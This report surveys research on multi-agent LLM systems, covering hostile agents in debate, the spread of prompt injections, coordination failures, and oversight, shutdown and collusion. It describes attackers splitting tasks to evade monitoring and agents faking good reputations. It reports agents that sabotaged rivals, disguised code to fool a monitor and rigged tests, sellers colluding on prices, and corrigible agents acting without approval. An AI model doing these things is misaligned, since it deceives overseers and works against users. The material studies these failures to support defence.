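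Reputation systems judge agents by their past behaviour. In RAPS, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, each agent checks the messages it receives and counts the useful and faulty ones from each sender. Both counts start at 1, so after four useful messages and one faulty one, the sender's estimated chance of misbehaving is 2/7, or 29%. Recent messages count for more than old ones. Agents also share their ratings, but they discount any that differ too much from their own experience unless they already trust the agent that sent them. The system steers work away from agents with poor reputations.

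Li and colleagues tested teams of five agents on MMLU and told the hostile agents to give misleading reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Hostile agents out of five | RAPS | RAPS without reputation | Ordinary debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 86.9 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 83.7 | 78.4 |
| 2 | 84.3 | 69.3 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 83.0 | 33.3 | 30.7 |

Reputation helped even when most agents were hostile, because the honest ones judged messages by their content rather than by how many agents agreed with them. This works only if the honest agents can recognise a wrong answer. The test also provides little evidence about patient attackers, which could behave well for months and still have an excellent reputation when they cheat on one important task.

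In the same tests, a hostile central controller did far more damage than a hostile ordinary agent. In a rival system called Puppeteer, one hostile ordinary agent reduced accuracy from 84.3% to 77.8%, but a hostile controller reduced it to 13.7%.

Agents can also learn whom to communicate with. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained teams of three to do this in *Agent Q-Mix*, then replaced one member with an agent that deliberately gave wrong answers. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by 2.86 percentage points, compared with 8.57 for ordinary debate and 10.00 for AutoGen, a widely used framework. The test had only 70 questions, so these losses amount to two, six and seven questions.

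### A different model as ally or attacker

In a debate, an agent with a good argument can correct the others, but a hostile agent can also mislead them. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. In its main test, three agents debated 262 hard mathematics problems, with three runs per problem.

One group consisted of three copies of Llama 3.1 70B. In the other two, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b replaced one copy. It was honest in one of these groups, and in the other it had instructions to defend a plausible wrong answer that the researchers had prepared.

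Nilayam and colleagues looked at what the honest Llama agents did after first reading the others' answers. They called a change harmful if the new answer was wrong, even if the old one had been wrong too.

| Third member | Answers changed | Harmful share of changes | Harmful changes as a share of all answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 12.3% | 89.1% | 11.0% | 41.8% |
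| Honest gpt-oss | 42.2% | 35.2% | 14.8% | 71.1% |
| Hostile gpt-oss | 44.2% | 90.0% | 39.8% | 21.8% |

With an honest gpt-oss, the Llama agents changed their answers much more often, and most of the changes were corrections. But gpt-oss is probably also much better at mathematics than Llama 3.1 70B. The study did not include a different model of equal ability, so the gain may come as much from skill as from diversity.

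With a hostile gpt-oss agent instead of a third Llama agent, the agents changed their answers more than three times as often. Almost the same share of those changes was harmful, so harmful changes rose from 11.0% to 39.8% of all answers, and final accuracy fell by about half.

The researchers also tested groups that already had a hostile member. They took the problems that every honest agent initially answered correctly and counted how often at least one of those agents ended up wrong. This happened on 13.6% of the problems with three honest Llamas and on 30.8% when one of the three was hostile. Replacing one of the two remaining honest Llamas with an honest gpt-oss lowered the figure to 6.1%.

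The fall from 31% to 6% may overstate how well gpt-oss protected its Llama partner, because gpt-oss was itself one of the two honest agents counted after the replacement, and a stronger model may be less likely to abandon a right answer. The effect had the same direction in groups based on GPT-4.1. On science questions, a hostile GPT-4.1 raised losses from 0.4% to 7.3%, and an honest gpt-oss reduced them to 2.6%. On mathematics, a hostile GPT-4.1 made almost no difference, but an honest gpt-oss still reduced losses from 9.1% to 5.4%.

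In a smaller test with GPT-4.1, the attacker did about as much harm by giving a wrong answer alone as by adding an elaborate false derivation. The study did not test several attackers working together, or an attacker that adapted to the problems.

### The break-even formula

An operator who adds a new model cannot be sure that it is honest. Nilayam and colleagues calculate how likely it would have to be hostile before adding it did more harm than good. The bonus is how far an honest peer lowers the harmful share of changes, here 89.1 − 35.2 = 53.9 points. The penalty is how far a hostile peer raises it, here 90.0 − 89.1 = 0.9 points. If q is the probability that the peer is hostile, adding it helps on average when

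(1 − q) × bonus > q × penalty.

The two sides are equal when

q = bonus / (bonus + penalty) = 53.9 / (53.9 + 0.9),

or about 98%. Read literally, this would justify adding a peer that is almost certainly hostile.

The result is so high because the harmful share was already 89% and had little room to rise. With final accuracy in the same formula, the bonus is 29.3 points, the penalty is 20.0 points, and the break-even probability drops to about 59%. The choice of measure matters in the other settings too.

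| Honest agents and task | Break-even from harmful share | Break-even from final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 88% | 96% |
| Llama with 1 billion parameters, school mathematics | 77% | 34% |

The formula also weights corrections and added errors equally. If losing a right answer mattered ten times as much as gaining one, the 59% in the first row would fall to about 13%.

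Even a well-chosen break-even figure does not protect against an attacker who chooses which tasks or suppliers to target. The formula assumes that q is the same for every task, which is reasonable for a supplier that occasionally ships a bad update. An attacker could instead have the new peer answer honestly on 99 tasks out of 100 and lie only on the one that changes the payment code. The operator would measure a q of 1%, far below any figure in the table, but q for that task would be 100%. An attacker can also wait for problems on which the other agents are unsure, or compromise whichever supplier has the weakest security.

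### How injected instructions spread

An attacker can influence a system without supplying an agent. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a comment in code. The agent may then follow them as if they came from its user.

The agent that reads the page often lacks the permissions the attacker wants, so the instructions have to reach an agent that has them. Yang and colleagues trace one attack of this kind from outside content, through agents that trust each other, to an agent that can run code or send email. Every step can look legitimate because the first agent has permission to read the page, its summary seems relevant, and the last agent receives the request from an agent it trusts. By then the summary may no longer mention the page, so the last agent cannot tell where the instructions originated.

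Some injected instructions also tell each agent to pass them on. Suppose every affected agent sends the text to four others. If one recipient in five follows it, each affected agent produces 0.8 new ones on average, and the spread tends to die out. If half follow it, each produces two on average, and the number of newly affected agents doubles at every step until few unaffected agents remain. Using different models can reduce the share of recipients that follow the text, and limiting which agents can message each other reduces the number that receive it.

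Shared memory makes an attack last longer. If an agent saves a malicious instruction in its notes, other agents may read it days after the operator has removed the page it came from. Sub-agents can also inherit the instruction from the agent that starts them. Attackers can divide an instruction into pieces that look harmless until an agent combines them, which defeats a filter that checks each message separately. Other attacks only cause disruption, making one agent after another stop working.

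### Attack transfer and extra suppliers

The benefit of using different models depends on how often an attack that works on one also works on another. Suppose an attacker has 100 texts that fool one login reviewer. Of these, 80 also fool a second copy of the same model, but only 30 fool a reviewer built on a different model. The mixed pair blocks more of the texts, but an attacker who can try them out in advance needs to find only one of the 30 that fool both reviewers. Testing attacks at random therefore makes a mixed team look safer than it is against such an attacker.

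Some attacks probably transfer between models better than others. A strange string of characters that exploits one model's weights may fail on another, even one trained with the same recipe. A plausible request in plain language is more likely to work on many models, because developers train all of them to follow such requests.

The debate experiments give indirect evidence of how much models differ. The same kind of hostile gpt-oss peer lowered final accuracy by 20 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.3 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was also much better at the problems, which would make a wrong answer easier to reject. None of these experiments tested whether hidden instructions transfer, so an operator would have to measure that on the models they use.

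Variety also gives an attacker more ways in. Each new model can bring another company that handles the data, another set of access keys, and more software to keep up to date. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. If one supplier provides all three agents, the chance that an attacker controls the whole team is 2%. With three suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 5.9%, but the chance that at least two are compromised falls to 0.12%.

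Using three suppliers is therefore safer if an attacker needs a majority of the agents, for example to approve a bad software change, but riskier if any one agent can do the damage alone, for example by leaking the source code.

### Isolation, permissions and recovery

An operator can limit what one agent can do alone. The login reviewers read code that a stranger may have written, so they should be able to report bugs but not to merge the change, send messages outside the company or open files unrelated to the review. A simple program can merge the change once enough reviewers have approved it and the tests pass. That program needs strong protection, but it does not interpret the text of the reviews, so a hidden instruction cannot override its rules.

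Permissions should not grow as a request passes between agents. A request that came from a web page should not become an order to send an email because trusted agents passed it on. Yang and colleagues describe defences that attach the user's original purpose to each delegated task, but keeping that information intact while agents summarise and rephrase the task is still an unsolved problem.

Isolation slows the spread of an attack. Reviewers can work in separate environments, without shared memory, until they have submitted their reports. But isolated agents cannot share facts that only one of them knows. A partial solution is to let them exchange only items that a program can check and that leave little room for hidden instructions, such as file names, line numbers and test results.

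Monitoring involves a similar choice. A monitor that watches one agent can miss an attack whose parts are spread over several. A central monitor sees more, but it concentrates sensitive information and control in one place, which makes it a better target.

Yang and colleagues found much less research on recovery than on how attacks spread. Switching off the compromised agent is not enough if its notes, sub-agents and permissions remain. A full recovery would include these steps:

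1. Pause the agent and all the sub-agents it started, and stop them from starting more.
2. Cancel their passwords and access keys, including any permissions they passed to other agents.
3. Use the logs to find everything that came from the attacker's input, such as messages, summaries, plans, saved memories and code.
4. Restore these from a copy made before the attacker got in, which may have been long before anyone noticed a problem.
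5. Repeat the affected decisions with clean inputs, preferably using a different model, since the same one may fall for the same attack.
6. Replay the attack in an isolated copy of the system before reconnecting the agents.

Step 3 is possible only if the system recorded where each piece of information came from, so the operator has to set up those records before an attack. An operator can restore a memory file but cannot take back an email or a leaked password, so the system should require human approval before an agent takes an action that cannot be undone.

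## Coordination failures and conflict between agents

A team of agents can fail even if every member is honest and good at its part of the job. The agents still have to divide the work, tell each other what they need to know and combine their results. Each of these steps takes time and can go wrong.

### Where coordination costs come from

Suppose one agent could build a new login page in 60 minutes. An orchestrator instead spends 5 minutes dividing the job among three sub-agents that work in parallel, one on the page, one on the server and one on the database. They take 15, 20 and 30 minutes, partly because each has to read some of the same code first. Combining their work takes 10 minutes. The page is ready after 5 + 30 + 10 = 45 minutes instead of 60, but the agents have worked for 80 minutes in total.

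Each stage can also introduce mistakes. If the orchestrator divides the job badly, two agents may build the same part while no agent builds another. A single agent has access to everything it has read, but an orchestrator has to compress this into a message and may leave out a detail, such as the fact that passwords can contain spaces. The parts may not fit together, for example if the page sends an "email" field and the server expects a "username". The first two agents have to wait for the third. If all three run tests on one shared database, one may delete records that another needs.

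Larger teams have more relationships to manage. Each of n agents can talk to n − 1 others, and counting each pair once gives

n(n − 1)/2

possible links. Three agents have 3 links, ten have 45 and eighty have 3,160. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, stress that this is the number of possible links, and that the agents may use only some of them. If one of the ten agents is an orchestrator and the others talk only to it, the number falls to nine, and for eighty agents it falls to 79.

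The orchestrator then becomes a single point of failure, meaning that the whole system stops if it breaks down. If it is slow, it delays every sub-agent, and if it misinterprets the task, it gives them all the wrong instructions.

Wu and colleagues also had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, using an older Kimi model. Agents usually used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. This is weak evidence that eight is the best team size, because total token use kept rising as teams grew, and the test did not measure whether larger teams built better applications.

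### Fourteen types of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces (records of the agents' messages and actions) from seven multi-agent systems. They sorted the failures into fourteen types in three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps, ignoring the task's requirements, not knowing when to stop |
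| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, acting against one's own stated reasoning |
| Checking the result | 24% | Stopping too early, skipping checks, approving wrong work |

Human annotators agreed closely on how to apply the categories, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled most of the traces.

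The taxonomy shows where teams fail, but not whether teamwork caused the failures. An agent working alone can also repeat a step or ignore a requirement. The two failure types that most clearly require a second agent, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, together made up less than 3% of failures. They may be more common, since a trace rarely shows what an agent should have said. The models used, such as GPT-4o, are also old now.

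Most of these systems gave their agents a shared workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the taxonomy to agents that work for different people and keep private information. Some of the original failure types, such as losing the shared conversation history, cannot occur in this setting, but new ones appear, such as never discovering that another agent has a useful ability.

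### Which tasks gain from more agents

Teams do best on jobs with parts that agents can complete separately. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs the sub-agents and checks their work.
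- In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its sub-agents can also message each other.

The researchers used nine models, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Teams and single agents had the same tools and similar total computing budgets, so each team member had a smaller budget than a single agent. The table shows how much two kinds of team raised or lowered the success rate compared with a single agent.

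| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news while another read the company's filings and a third assessed its operations. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another. Looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could see the inventory, so only the work of the team's third agent was necessary.

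Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all tasks and team types was −0.3%. The bug-fixing and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each, so small differences on them are weak evidence.

These results look much worse for teams than Anthropic's 90.2% gain on its internal research test, probably in part because teams and single agents had equal budgets. Anthropic's multi-agent system used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, according to Epoch AI. A team can therefore be worth paying for even if a single agent would make better use of a small budget.

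A single agent's success rate best predicted whether a team would help. When it was above about 45%, adding agents usually made results worse. This rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the bug-fixing and command-line tasks. It has exceptions, such as the decentralised teams' gain on office tasks, and the study's 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls it a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

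Kim and colleagues later tested three newer models on web research. The best team raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%. This fits the rule, since the model that did best alone gained least. But the researchers' statistical model had predicted that hybrid teams would do best with all three models, and they did best with none. The statistical model had identified the best structure for 87% of held-out cases in the original data, but its predictions may not carry over to new models.

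### How the structure affects errors

One agent's mistake can create extra work for the whole team when it reaches the others. Kim and colleagues estimated this effect from the agents' records, setting a single agent at 1. Independent teams scored 17.2, decentralised teams 7.8, hybrid teams 5.1 and centralised teams 4.4. The orchestrator probably kept the centralised figure down by checking the sub-agents' work before combining it.

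Independent teams had an error score of 17.2, but they failed only 1.18 times as often as single agents, on an average of 63.0% of tasks compared with 53.4%. Once the analysis accounted for other differences between the teams, the error score alone did not predict their success. The independent teams were also easy to beat, because the system did not even take a vote on their answers.

Checking and discussion add many turns to a task. A single agent needed 7.2 turns per task on average, an independent team 11.4, a decentralised team 26.1, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. With a fixed budget, more turns leave less room for thinking in each one. Hybrid teams also had the highest rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

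### Two agents editing the same software

Software projects are a hard test of coordination because a change in one file can break another. *CooperBench* (2026) gave two agents one feature each to add to the same project, then merged their code and tested it. Pairs based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

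The agents could message each other, and spent up to 20% of their budget doing so. According to CooperBench's summary of the results, this reduced conflicts between their edits but did not make the combined work succeed more often. The summary attributes 42% of failures to wrong expectations about the partner's work, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an agent that told its partner not to add a certain section, warning that it would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section.

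In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) published further tests using GPT-5.5. When agents could copy each other's changes through Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, 32% of pairs submitted identical code that contained only one of the two features. In another arrangement, a lead agent merged the two agents' work. Their edits conflicted in 79% of pairs, and the lead turned most of these conflicts into working code. But the lead became the weak point, as 87% of the remaining failures came from incomplete or broken merges.

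### A swarm that searched for security flaws

Coordination is easier when agents do not depend on each other's work. In one experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and they shared a forum where they reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, other agents searched separately, each in a part of the code the researchers had assigned it.

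With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 9.9 per million), while the separate searchers found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3.2 per million). However, roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core code where the separate searchers had to look. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

The swarm found 266 flaws and the separate searchers found 21, with only 12 appearing in both sets. Anthropic therefore describes the methods as largely complementary, but of the flaws that only one method found, 254 came from the swarm and nine from the separate searchers.

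The agents in the swarm built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, which may have helped. But their freedom to search wherever they liked may also have helped. To measure the value of coordination, the researchers would have to compare the swarm with 45 agents that had the same freedom and budget but no forum.

### Game-building swarms of up to 80 agents

Anthropic also had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. This time the agents depended on each other's code. They proposed changes as pull requests, which become part of the shared program only when someone merges them.

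As the swarms grew, the agents merged a smaller share of their pull requests, with the steepest declines for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In swarms of 80 agents, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes by hardly working together, with the typical agent keeping to files it had written almost entirely by itself. A count of merged changes would make this look like good teamwork, so Anthropic also measured how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work.

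All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and speeds that did not suit human players. Avoiding conflicts therefore did not lead the swarms to a good shared design, and Anthropic concludes that the models need a lot of human direction on this kind of project.

### When every agent makes the same choice

Copies of one model can interfere with each other because they tend to make the same decision in the same situation. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked another swarm to build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar problems.

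A choice that is harmless for one agent can overload a system if every agent makes it. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

These agents had nearly identical instructions and histories, and Anthropic expects more variety in real use. Using several models might also help, but there are simpler solutions. An orchestrator can give each agent a different branch name, and a queue can limit how often each agent sends requests or make it wait a random time before retrying. Anthropic also suggests a central forum where agents agree on rules, but this only works if the agents are willing to use it. Communication also has risks. In another Anthropic experiment, sellers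 used a private channel to fix prices.

### Three agents with incompatible goals

Conflict can also arise because agents have different goals. Anthropic set up three copies of the same model and told each to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, such as Rust, TypeScript or Go. The agents did not know about each other at first, and each had enough access to the shared machine to lock the others out. Anthropic did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours. It based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use.

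Each agent quickly assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped the others' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program report that it was written in TypeScript so a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which all the agents agreed to stop or to settle the matter in some other way. In many successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to intervene. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly ended within two hours.

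The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some of the runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out and only later reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at cooperating and can use force more quickly.

In some truces, the agents also ignored what the users wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers gave up their assignments. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The contests ended the fighting, but the users who had asked for the other languages had no say in them.

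The conflict came from contradictory instructions and the power to enforce them, not from differences between models, since all three agents ran on the same one. A simple program that let only one agent at a time replace the shared software, and showed which agents were waiting, would have revealed the contradiction before any agent resorted to sabotage. Someone responsible for the software would still have to choose the language.

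### The extra costs of mixing models

Mixed teams can avoid some shared errors, but their members may differ in ability and in how they write and interpret messages. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. The seven centralised teams solved 12.6 percentage points fewer tasks on average than a team using only the stronger model. The six decentralised teams did 2 points better on average, mostly because of their stronger members.

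In all three model families, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong sub-agents did slightly better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak sub-agents. With Claude models, for example, the success rates were 42% and 37%. For a team made up only of the stronger Claude model, the paper gives 43% in one place and 32% in another, so it is unclear whether mixing strong and weak Claude models helped or hurt.

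A team that mixes models can do worse than single-model teams even when the models have similar ability. When Gemini 2.5 Pro directed GPT-5 sub-agents, the team solved 17% of the tasks, while teams made up of either model alone solved 37% and 34%. The two models may have misinterpreted each other's messages or tended to divide work differently, but Kim and colleagues did not establish the cause. This was also the only centralised team they tested that combined models from different companies.

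An agent's message can also be unusable because it is in the wrong format. *MASLab* (2025) analysed a system in which one step must list the agents to recruit in a fixed format. When the system used a small Qwen2.5 model, format errors caused 57% of its failures on a set of mathematics problems. *MASLab* chose this case because it was unusually bad, and current models probably follow formats better. But the risk grows with every new model whose output the other agents' software has to read.

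A more capable model may cooperate less well. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested agents that were instructed to maximise the group's revenue and could share information at no loss to themselves. Groups using OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while groups using the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Designers who mix models therefore have to test how they work together as well as how they perform alone.

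### Which remedies have evidence

Clearer roles help when agents fail because their roles are vague. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role instructions in ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, and its success rate on a set of programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. Changing the workflow to check the result against the overall goal raised it to 40.6%. But in Anthropic's game experiment, assigning teams for programming, art and testing made little difference, as did naming one agent chief executive. Role titles alone probably do little if there is no reliable way to check and combine the work.

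The evidence for lead agents is stronger, especially for combining work. They resolved most of the conflicts in the later CooperBench tests, and centralised teams did best on financial analysis. Wu and colleagues' system, in which a coordinator directs specialists, completed 84% of the required features, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, but used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long. It scored about the same as Claude Code (85.7% and 82.0% respectively) but was slower. The benefit of a lead agent depends on the alternative, and a system that relies on one needs a tested way to replace it or undo a bad merge.

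Direct evidence also supports shared protocols, which are fixed rules for how agents interact. In *AgentRoom*, coding agents can claim a file before editing it, report their status and message everyone, while the file system automatically merges simultaneous edits. Two such agents did better than separate attempts with the same amount of computing. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers removed the claims and messages but kept the automatic merging. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, explicit protocols roughly doubled the results of models that lacked the skill to cooperate, while models that withheld information responded better to a small reward for sharing. Protocols are harder to impose on agents from different developers, and *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) argues that fixed protocols are too rigid for the varied situations such agents will meet.

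Developers can also train agents to cooperate. Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that this would replace hand-written instructions about which agents to start and what each should do. Moonshot AI's Agent Swarm is a partial example, since the company trains only the orchestrator. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* reports that the Kimi K2.5 model, from early 2026, scored 60.6% with a single agent and 78.4% with the swarm on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, and that the swarm was 4.5 times faster. This comparison does not separate the effect of training from the effect of using more agents.

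Training several agents together has given mixed results so far. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) used the same method on three games. In one, the agents learned to divide the work. In another, the team scored well while one agent did everything and its partner stood idle. In the third, the score hardly changed, but the agents learned to harvest a shared resource without exhausting it. A team's score is therefore a poor measure of whether its members cooperate. Training also takes more computing resources as the number of agents grows, which limited the study to small models.

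Feedback also has to suit how the team is organised. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) trained agents on another model's comparisons of their joint work. This improved cooperation when the comparing model and the agents were organised the same way, either both with a central manager or both without one. The training did poorly in most areas when agents without a manager learned from centralised comparisons, because the agents and the comparing model then had different information.

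Agents that learn together can also interfere with each other's learning. *JoMoHa* (2026) trains one model to write the harness that another uses to solve tasks. A poor harness makes the second model fail. The second model may then learn the wrong lessons from its failures, which gives the first model misleading feedback. JoMoHa tries to prevent this by training both models on the outcome of the same attempt and updating them on different schedules. Joint training could reduce the misunderstandings in mixed teams, but replacing one model later might mean retraining the team.

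## Oversight, collusion, accountability and shutdown

Agents that coordinate well can still do something nobody wanted. Testing each agent separately may not reveal this, because the harm can come from how their actions combine.

### Harmless steps with a harmful result

Suppose two agents maintain a company's website. One changes the login code to log every request in full, which helps engineers trace faults. This looks safe because only two engineers can open the log. At the same time, the other agent gives outside contractors access to the log, which looks safe because the log has so far held only error codes. Each change would be harmless on its own, but together they expose customers' passwords to the contractors.

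A reviewer who reads either change alone will probably approve it. To find the problem, someone has to state a rule about the whole system, such as "nobody outside the company can read a password", and check that it still holds after both changes are made.

Attackers can also split up a harmful job on purpose. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude divide the campaign into tasks that looked innocent, then gave them to sub-agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the campaign as a whole. Anderson adds that developers' safety reports on new models contain very few tests of groups of agents.

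In their survey of multi-agent security, Yang and colleagues distinguish failures that get worse when agents interact from failures that appear only in combination, like the password log. Other problems, such as collusion, exist only as a relationship between agents. The test described earlier, running the system without the connection between agents, can't measure collusion because it removes that relationship.

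### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

A corrigible agent lets the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of corrigible agents may not be corrigible as a group.

They build on an earlier model, the off-switch game, in which a single agent can act at once, wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. Acting brings a benefit u, which may be negative, and switching off brings 0. The agent is unsure what u is. The human knows, but sometimes chooses badly, and approves the action with probability

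e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1).

The human almost always chooses correctly when β is close to 0 and chooses almost at random when β is very large. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as acting or switching itself off. Waiting lets the human block a harmful action, but the human may also block a good one.

If the agent's belief about u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is corrigible exactly when

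|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

When σ and β are both 1, it waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above 0.5 it is confident enough to act without asking, and below −0.5 it switches itself off.

Agrawal and colleagues then imagine two agents that each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who can stop either. An agent can also launch its campaign without the manager's consent. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, again with σ and β equal to 1. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total value is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's.

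The table shows the result each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible on its own. If agent 2 is off, for example, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. But if both plan to wait, agent 1 can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, since it expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting. When agent 2 launches, agent 1 still prefers launching (−0.10) to waiting (−0.18).

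Neither agent can now gain by changing only its own choice, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. It is the game's only equilibrium without random choices, and both agents expect less from it than if both had waited. Each launches because it expects the other campaign to lose money, and the manager might otherwise run only that one.

Corrigibility carries over to the group if the value of several actions together is the sum of their separate values. Each agent's contribution then doesn't depend on what the others do, so their choices give it no reason to stop waiting. Even a small interaction between the actions' values can change this. For example, an agent might expect its action to be worth 0.4 alone, with an extra 0.15 if both actions are done. If the other agent acts, the first expects to add 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it no longer waits.

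The advertising result assumes that two agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs and answer to one person. It also assumes that they maximise expected value, are very close to the point at which each would stop waiting even if it were alone, and can override the manager. An operator who gives only the manager the power to launch campaigns doesn't have to rely on the agents' willingness to wait. The theorem can't be used to estimate how often real agents would resist, but it does mean that an agent that passes a shutdown test on its own may still not wait when others are active.

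An earlier version of the paper has a less discouraging example, in which two countries' AI systems respond to the same cyber threat. Each gets a payoff of 6 if both wait and 3 if both act, and Agrawal and colleagues show that both outcomes are stable. In this example, a believable sign that the other system is waiting could be enough to prevent a rush to act.

### Would different models refuse to collude?

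Collusion is cooperation between agents that their designers or users did not authorise and that works against those people's interests. It matters most when an operator relies on some agents to check others.

In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), Eric Drexler argues that highly capable AI systems would not inevitably act together against people. He argues that collusion would be fragile among systems with different training, knowledge and aims, especially if the operator limits their communication and gives them separate, short tasks. The operator can also reward one system for finding faults in another's work, so that a deception fails if a single checker exposes it.

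Evan Hubinger's essay *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020) explores what happens if advanced AI systems are mostly copies or close relatives of one another, which he thinks likely because training a model costs far more than running it. Such systems could cooperate easily, so conflict between them would be less of a danger. They would also probably be either all aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intended, or all misaligned. If they are misaligned, people may get no early warning from one system misbehaving, because the systems could wait and act together.

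If five checkers each have a 30% chance of reporting a harmful plan and decide independently, all five will stay silent about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If they are copies that always decide alike, all five will stay silent 70% of the time. Drexler's argument depends on making the checkers' decisions independent, and using different base models may not do that if developers train them in similar ways.

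Anthropic's pricing experiment supports Hubinger's view that copies coordinate easily. Three to eight agents played competing sellers with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

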